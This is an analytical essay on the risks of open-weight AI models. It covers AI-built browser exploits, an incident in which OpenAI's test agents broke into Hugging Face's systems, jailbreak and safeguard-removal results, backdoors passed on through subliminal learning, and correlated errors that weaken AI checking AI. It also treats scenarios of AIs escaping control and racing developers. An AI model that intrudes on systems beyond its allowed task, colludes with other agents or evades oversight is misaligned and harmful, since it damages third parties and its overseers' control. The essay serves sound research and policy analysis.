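Publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix in Firefox's public code and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version came out. It broke into all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, in one case within 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

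Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, although the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. For the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. They made no claim about whether AI favours attackers overall.

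New fixes create a different problem from old flaws. Once an open model can turn a fix into an attack, defenders have to install each fix before attackers can study it. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a fix into an attack. Fixing more flaws also means publishing more clues for attackers. Defenders can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. More compute would help Mozilla find flaws, but it wouldn't get users to restart their browsers to install the fixes.

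Models will keep getting better at breaking into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra in the spring of 2027.

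### Whether the expected wave of attacks came

In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, according to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a consultant who said that same month that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

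Actual harm has been harder to show. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, September 2026) reported that attackers were using AI for things like scam messages and cloned websites, but that attacks on previously unknown flaws had not increased. Criminals still make good money from years-old flaws, so they have little reason to look for new ones. This is reassuring about open models in the short term, though it also means many organisations take years to install fixes.

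The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in early October, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 was comparable, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of a change. Later that month, so many critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of repairs.

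A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence. Defenders disclose flaws when they find and fix them, so the rise partly reflects successful defense, and nobody has shown how many of the October flaws came from open models. A few months without a catastrophe are evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence about models that can do what GPT-6 Astra does.

### The attack on Hugging Face

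The best-documented AI attack of 2026 came from closed models. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system had broken into its infrastructure and carried out thousands of actions. Five days later, as Cyber Daily reported, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents. The company had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, on a benchmark of hacking ability, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. According to Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

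Hugging Face first tried commercial models to work out what the agents had done, but this required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

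Zuckerberg cited this case in the August essay, writing that companies like Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", which isn't quite accurate. Hugging Face used the model to analyse its logs, and EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) notes that its security team had already contained the intrusion. The analysis was still valuable, because a company has to know what an intruder touched before it can be sure it has repaired the damage. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model that no supplier can restrict, but not that open models stop attacks.

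A closed supplier could have met the same need by exempting verified security teams from its filters, much as Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for an exemption, whereas it can download an open model immediately. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future made a similar case for shared access, citing the danger of AI attacks on voting and benefits systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

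The attack fits badly with the rest of Meta's argument. Zuckerberg counts the leading laboratories among the defenders, and they usually are, but their greater compute gives no protection when their own models get out of control. OpenAI had far more compute than Hugging Face, and better models than the one Hugging Face used, yet OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to pause advanced AI, told Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times.

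### Safeguards after release

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that run closed models add filters, monitor use and ban abusive customers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to remove most refusals. When Zuckerberg's 2024 letter came out, the newsletter Transformer objected that he promised to reduce risks before release but didn't acknowledge how easily people could undo this work.

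Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not substantially so.

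This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses, because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But the result depends on the model being fairly weak. A developer that ran the same test on a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might find that no safeguard added before release would be enough.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model could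 still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The method also looks harder to apply to hacking, because fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

The strongest open models of 2026 have had weaker protection, and testers often didn't need to fine-tune them. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers just asked again. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but Ament and colleagues also triggered no safeguards in their Firefox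 experiments.

### Biology

Zuckerberg was more cautious about biology. In the 2026 essay he called for "additional humility", because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wrote that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to emerge.

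The concession is reasonable for a closed model because its developer can restrict it the same day. It works poorly for open weights because the models that caused the harm would remain in circulation after the strategy changed. It also assumes that the first examples of harm will be small enough to learn from. A failed attempt or a minor poisoning would give useful warning, but the first sign of an engineered contagious disease might be an epidemic.

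Biological defence is also slow for reasons that more compute can only partly change. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. An international effort aims to cut this to 100 days, but making and delivering billions of doses would take more time. According to SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. If that lag holds for dangerous skills, defenders who spot a threat in a closed model can't count on having a vaccine ready before an open model catches up.

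Zuckerberg's proposals for biology rely less on superior compute than his general argument does. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and to approve treatments faster. Controls on materials could help a great deal, because an attacker with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. They would help whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

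### Image abuse and ordinary crime

The clearest documented harm from open weights involves sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found over 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders could download an open image model, fine-tune it on pictures of a particular child and run it offline, where no company would notice. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of such images.

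Defenders' compute is of limited use here. It can help platforms find and remove copies, but it can't undo the harm to a child whose likeness somebody has already used. Safeguards added to later models also don't change earlier releases. Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion in late 2022, but people who wanted such images could keep using version 1.5.

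For fraud and hacking, the record is less one-sided. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a paid service for writing scam emails, which reportedly ran on an open-weight model from 2021. In August 2025 another security company, ESET, found ransomware that used one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to write its code as it ran, but the ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The most serious cases made public in 2025 involved a closed model. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

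Anthropic knew about the attacks because it could see its customers' activity, and it banned the accounts. No one can monitor what people do with downloaded weights in the same way, so public cases undercount the misuse of open models by an unknown amount. We therefore can't conclude from these attacks that criminals prefer closed models.

### More than a search engine?

Some of these crimes would have happened without open models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that analysts measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Their test asks six things:

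- what the threat is
- how serious it already is without open models
- what defences already exist
- what evidence there is that open models make it worse
- how easily society can defend against the added danger
- how uncertain the answers are, and what they assume

They found that most earlier studies had skipped several of these steps. On the evidence then available, they thought open models added little to the danger of automated hacking but considerably more to the danger of fake intimate images.

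Zuckerberg used a version of this test in the 2024 letter. He argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model can enable more harm than information people can quickly find through Google. This was a fair defence for text models in 2024. RAND had reported that January that teams' plans for a hypothetical biological attack were not significantly more viable when they had a language model than when they had the internet alone.

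The comparison with a search engine no longer holds for hacking. A search engine can find Mozilla's published fix, but a model can also spend a day turning that fix into a working attack, diagnosing each crash along the way. Experts could already do this, so the marginal risk comes from how many more people can now do it for about $1,000. The cost of trying is also falling. AISI estimated that an attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

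The evidence on biology is more mixed. In a trial in the summer of 2025, researchers asked 153 novices to do laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but not significantly. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable beginners to do a virologist's lab work. But open models have since overtaken the closed models used in the trial, so it doesn't show what a beginner, let alone a trained biologist, could do with the open models of late 2026.

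The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with open models that were already available, which is the right comparison for deciding whether one more release does harm. But if every developer does this, each can correctly find that its model adds only a little while the total risk keeps growing. If ten successive releases each increase what an attacker can do by 10%, the combined effect is to multiply it by about 2.6. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open-weight models need different regulation from models behind a company's interface, and this build-up is one reason, because old releases stay available.

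## Whether many AI systems would check one another

Defenders with more compute are meant to check people who misuse AI. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg also addressed what would check the AI itself. He rejected the hope that developers, given enough time, could produce one benevolent superintelligence. He argued that because people's values conflict, a single system would have to favor some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone.

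He wanted as many people and businesses as possible to have superintelligent agents loyal to their users' goals. He expected the agents to compete and check each other, as people and firms do in a market, and thought it would help if several laboratories trained models with different values. He thought the "most dangerous scenario" was a leading laboratory training powerful models and keeping them for itself, even if it cited safety, because no other system could check those models.

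When people's values conflict, no system can give everyone what they want. Courts and parliaments can't either, but people accept many of their decisions because the procedure is fair. Giving everyone an agent doesn't remove the conflicts, and may mean that whoever has the stronger agent wins them. The argument about secret models is better, but it supports prompt access more than open weights, because a laboratory can let outsiders use its best model through a paid service without publishing the weights.

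Zuckerberg also argued that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests. Users can tell whether an agent ordered the right ingredients, but not how it would behave in a situation that hasn't come up. Users could miss the fault that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 for this reason.

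### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom examined almost the same argument in 2016, that close competition might produce many AIs of similar ability, built by different people for different purposes. If people lost control of one, the others, presumably still under human control, could restrain it. He found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness.

His most basic objection was that having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve people or stay under their control. Competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs could likewise keep each other in check while people lost out. They might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

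Copies or slight modifications of one design might also share a control flaw. Bostrom thought openness could make this more likely, because laboratories would reuse each other's code and algorithms instead of inventing their own. The objection applies to Meta's plan, in which billions of agents would run on a few Meta models. The agents would have different goals because their users do, but a fault in the underlying model could affect all of them at once.

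AIs that work properly on their own can still cause trouble together. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because simple trading programs reacted to one another. More capable AIs might interact in ways that are harder to foresee.

Even a balance that protected people might not last, since one AI or a coalition could make a breakthrough that put it ahead of all the others. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI could pull ahead in this way. He hopes several laboratories will reach self-improvement together, but the balance wouldn't ensure that they do.

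Bostrom added that if having several AIs did help, it might be better for one developer to build them all, because that developer could make them equally strong. But they would probably be more alike than AIs from different developers. Openness may bring in more developers while making their designs more similar, so he thought it could either increase or reduce diversity among AIs.

### When the argument could work

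Bostrom did describe assumptions under which openness would help in this way. If AIs with different goals check each other even when they share a design, having several developers would help, because they would naturally give their AIs different goals. A single developer would not do this, since an AI with somebody else's goals wouldn't be working purely for that developer. If no AI could seize control alone or in a coalition, the AIs might compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, as companies do.

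This is close to Zuckerberg's picture, but companies compete under laws that a state enforces. Bostrom doubted that the balance would last long, or treat people well, without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. He suggested a less attractive comparison to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities, each hoping to be safe by siding with a winner.

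Zuckerberg assumes a strong state when he writes about crime, which partly meets Bostrom's condition within a country. But no comparable body has authority over both America and China, and Zuckerberg wants America to lead. Enforcement of the balance would therefore be weakest between the countries with the strongest AIs.

### Why a singleton might be safer

Bostrom had another worry about a world of many powers, which applies even if every AI obeys its owner perfectly. Openness makes a singleton less likely, which he thought "might be catastrophic". One of his examples was an engineered microorganism that some independent group would eventually release.

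Bostrom's other example was digital minds. If software can do a person's work, its owner profits by making more copies until the last one earns only what it costs to run. There could then be a vast number of digital minds working as hard as possible for only their upkeep, and they might be able to suffer. A country that passed laws to protect them would lose the business to countries that didn't, because software moves easily across borders. Only coordination among all the countries involved could prevent this, and he thought that might be easier if fewer groups had advanced AI.

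A singleton has a single agency at the top, but that agency could be democratic rather than controlled by a few. Someone could therefore want a singleton and still consistently oppose a small group capturing the future. Zuckerberg's essay leaves out the possibility of a democratic singleton because it treats absolute power as the alternative to a balance of power.

His distrust is still partly justified, because a democratic singleton could become despotic and no outside power would be left to resist it. Bostrom's paper doesn't explain how to prevent that. Countries might reduce both dangers by staying independent but jointly enforcing limits on a few technologies.

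### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Nobody can yet test whether superintelligent AIs would share a control flaw, but researchers can test whether current models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the formula

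similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what one would expect from two models of the same accuracy that err independently. If two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right, they will agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Zero means they err independently and one means they are identical. (The full version also uses the probability a model gives each answer.)

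The researchers divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

Nine models also marked other models' written answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Adjusting for the models' real accuracy reduced this to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the marker. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Such a bias would weaken any system in which AIs check each other, because a model is likely to overlook mistakes it would make itself.

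In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Sharing a developer or basic design made models' errors more alike, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

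The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but someone wrongly rejected by one model can't count on another to correct the mistake.

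Wrong answers on a quiz are only indirect evidence about control, because a model can be wrong about history and still obey its user. Emergent misalignment is closer to Bostrom's concern. It appeared in GPT-4o and in several families of open models, so models can share this kind of flaw without sharing weights.

### Shared descent and what it passes on

Open weights lead many people to build on the same few models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used developers' own labels to trace family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs did, but the researchers did not compare the models' behaviour. The trees probably understate how many models are related, because they treat different sizes of the same Qwen release as unrelated.

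Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of newly derived language models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. At Qwen's latest share, two new derived models picked at random would both descend from Qwen about 48% of the time. The two might come from different Qwen models, and many derived models get little use, but hobbyists and companies that look independent often start from the same developer's work.

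When two models share a starting point, one can pass traits to the other through training data in which nobody can see those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it on open models. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers cats.

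Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student can also pick up the preference for cats. That preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which back doors, hidden triggers for unusual behaviour, spread the same way. Checking the training data for anything suspicious wouldn't catch them.

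The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues got it when they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, and in 13% with no instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether models must be related for hidden traits to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a liking for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested models before any chat training and found that traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. A shared base model probably makes hidden transmission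 easier, but using unrelated models doesn't rule it out.

### Whether closed models are any less alike

If openness were the main reason that models resemble each other, the leading closed models should be more varied. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked open and closed models to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. They then worked out how many independent judges a group of *n* was worth, given the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors:

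*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

On 400 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six closed and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

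Three closed models from three rival companies were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. If two such models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen only 8% of the time.

The errors of closed and open models had a correlation of just 0.07. By the same calculation, a small open model would miss only about 45% of the closed model's mistakes, even though it is a much worse judge. It would also wrongly object to about a third of the closed model's correct choices, so someone would have to separate the real problems from the false alarms.

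These figures may exaggerate how alike closed models are. If the benchmark's labels were wrong on 3% of the pairs, accurate models would all seem to make the same mistakes on those pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. The open models were also small and from 2024, so the difference may be between strong and weak models more than between closed and open ones. A leading open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro might resemble Claude as closely as GPT does.

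Forecasting avoids the problem of wrong labels, because the outcome shows which answer was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the typical correlation for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

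Bostrom was therefore right that many nominally separate AIs might share flaws, and many models now descend from the same open weights. But keeping weights secret hasn't made the leading models very different from each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this is partly because companies train on overlapping public data, distill from common models and use the same tests.

### Several developers or one

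Defenders of Zuckerberg's view can reply that partly independent AIs are still better than a single unchecked AI. Models from different developers are usually less alike than copies. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when both estimates came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a smaller difference among 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

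How much this helps depends on what happens when only one AI goes wrong. Suppose two equally strong AIs each have a 10% chance of escaping control:

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Exactly one fails | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical flaws) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 19% |

A single AI would bring a 10% risk of disaster. With two AIs and a correlation of 0.56, the risk falls to 6% if the sound AI always contains the other, but rises to 14% if it never does. The break-even point is the same for any correlation below one: a second AI reduces the risk only if a sound AI contains a rogue one more than half the time. Less correlation makes the second AI more helpful above that point and more harmful below it. (This assumes that having a rival doesn't make either AI more likely to fail.)

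The reply is therefore reasonable if containment usually works, but it supports having several developers more than it supports open weights. Several closed laboratories could check each other, and Zuckerberg counts on them to do so. Open models could still add a different kind of check, as Hossain and colleagues' results suggest, and no laboratory could withdraw those models.

To judge whether such a balance would work, researchers would need to know how often models from different developers fail at the same time in tests of deception, sabotage and evading monitoring. Who developed the models is a poor guide to this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, found that a checker from a different model family shared as many errors as one from the same family. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures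 directly, and again whenever a model changes.

Researchers would also need to know whether a model would report another's misbehavior, ignore it or join in, and whether anyone would act on the report. Even when some models are right, the others can easily outvote them. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

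Containment is the hardest thing to measure. Tests can show how often one current model stops another in a simulated company or network, but a superintelligent AI might find ways around its rivals that no current model would think of. Zuckerberg's argument holds only if the sound AIs win most of those contests, and his comparison with competition between people gives little reason to expect that they would.

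## Whether openness tightens the race and removes the option to pause

Several developers whose AIs might check one another are also rivals trying to finish first. Bostrom saw the main drawback of openness as keeping these rivals close together, so that the leader could no longer take some precautions without risking its lead.

### What a long lead allows

A developer that is far ahead can pause to finish its safety work. Bostrom thought that part of a control method might depend on the details of the particular AI, in which case nobody could design or install it until the rest of the system was nearly complete. In his example, this last part takes six months to design, build and test. A team with a one-year lead can do this work and still launch first. If a team with a one-month lead does it, a rival that skips the work can launch five months earlier.

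A long lead also lets a developer accept a weaker system because it is safer. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long enough lead could use the slower AI until somebody found a safety method that didn't reduce its speed. If no such method existed, the developer could use the time to arrange a worldwide agreement against launching the faster, unsafe kind.

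The number of rivals matters as well as how close they are to each other. In a large enough group, at least one team will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to hold back.

Zuckerberg describes a similar trap in Meta's August essay. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't let its system direct a lot of compute to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". This is Bostrom's point about handicaps, applied to the precaution of limiting that compute. But Zuckerberg's remedy is to build more compute, while Bostrom's analysis implies that fewer close rivals would be better.

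### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry in a small mathematical model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

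A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

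*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. The leader can be exactly as careful as its lead permits. Averaging over all the leads that chance might produce gives the probability of disaster, which for *µ* ≥ *e* is

1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*)

With two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. Setting *µ* at 2 means that the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With *µ* still at 2, the three formulas give these risks:

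| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely. So does more knowledge about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak or in a close contest has more reason to take risks. But if teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large, adding teams can make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When *µ* and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

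Openness could change every one of these quantities. It lets more teams compete and gives outsiders more information about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely fixes *µ* and people can do little about it, but sharing code would make teams' capabilities more alike, which means a lower *µ* in the formulas. These changes mostly raise the risk. Lower enmity would reduce it, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust.

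When everyone's capability is known, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of the spread in capability (*µ*) to enmity (*e*). If two teams face a 42% risk and openness halves the spread in capability, the risk rises to 67%. Adding three teams raises it to 83%. If openness also halves enmity, the risk for the five teams falls to 67%. This is still above the original 42% because the lower enmity exactly offsets the narrower spread but not the extra competitors.

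The model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release an AI model every few weeks and can learn from each other's accidents. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which Brundage had disputed in 2014, and it includes no government to punish recklessness. Its percentages therefore show the direction of each factor's effect and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

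In the model, if capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a third team further back makes no difference unless it catches up. If the closest rival to a leading closed laboratory is another closed laboratory, an open-weight model three months behind may therefore add little to the pressure on the leader.

### When rivals came close

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best test of how leaders react when an open-weight model suddenly comes close to catching up. A week later, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". At the end of the month he said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. Altman was describing something close to Bostrom's mechanism, in which a smaller lead pushes the leader to move faster. The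 evidence that OpenAI actually sped up is weaker. It released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced that plan before R1 came out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. In the race model, with *µ* at 2, enmity at 1 and everyone's capability known, a fourth team raises the risk from 53% to 61%, and a sixth raises it from 67% to 72%. By these figures, R1 made the race somewhat more dangerous, but most of the danger was there already. Amodei concluded that export controls had become "even more existentially important" as a way to preserve the lead by holding the rival back.

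R1 also had several features that could each have caused alarm: downloadable weights, a paper on its training, a free app, very low prices and a Chinese developer. A closed Chinese model of the same quality would probably have worried the US government too.

The most famous scramble in the industry followed the launch of a closed product, OpenAI's ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red" and announced a rival, Bard, within about ten weeks. But OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, a design that Google's researchers had published in 2017. Open science therefore helped create this close race, as Bostrom's argument predicts, though he also thought that ideas published long before the critical stage would probably have spread anyway.

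Competition has also reduced the time for safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure; OpenAI was then competing with Google, Meta and xAI. Of these three, only Meta regularly released the weights of its main models, so open weights can explain at most part of the hurry.

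### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers allow for this pressure in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

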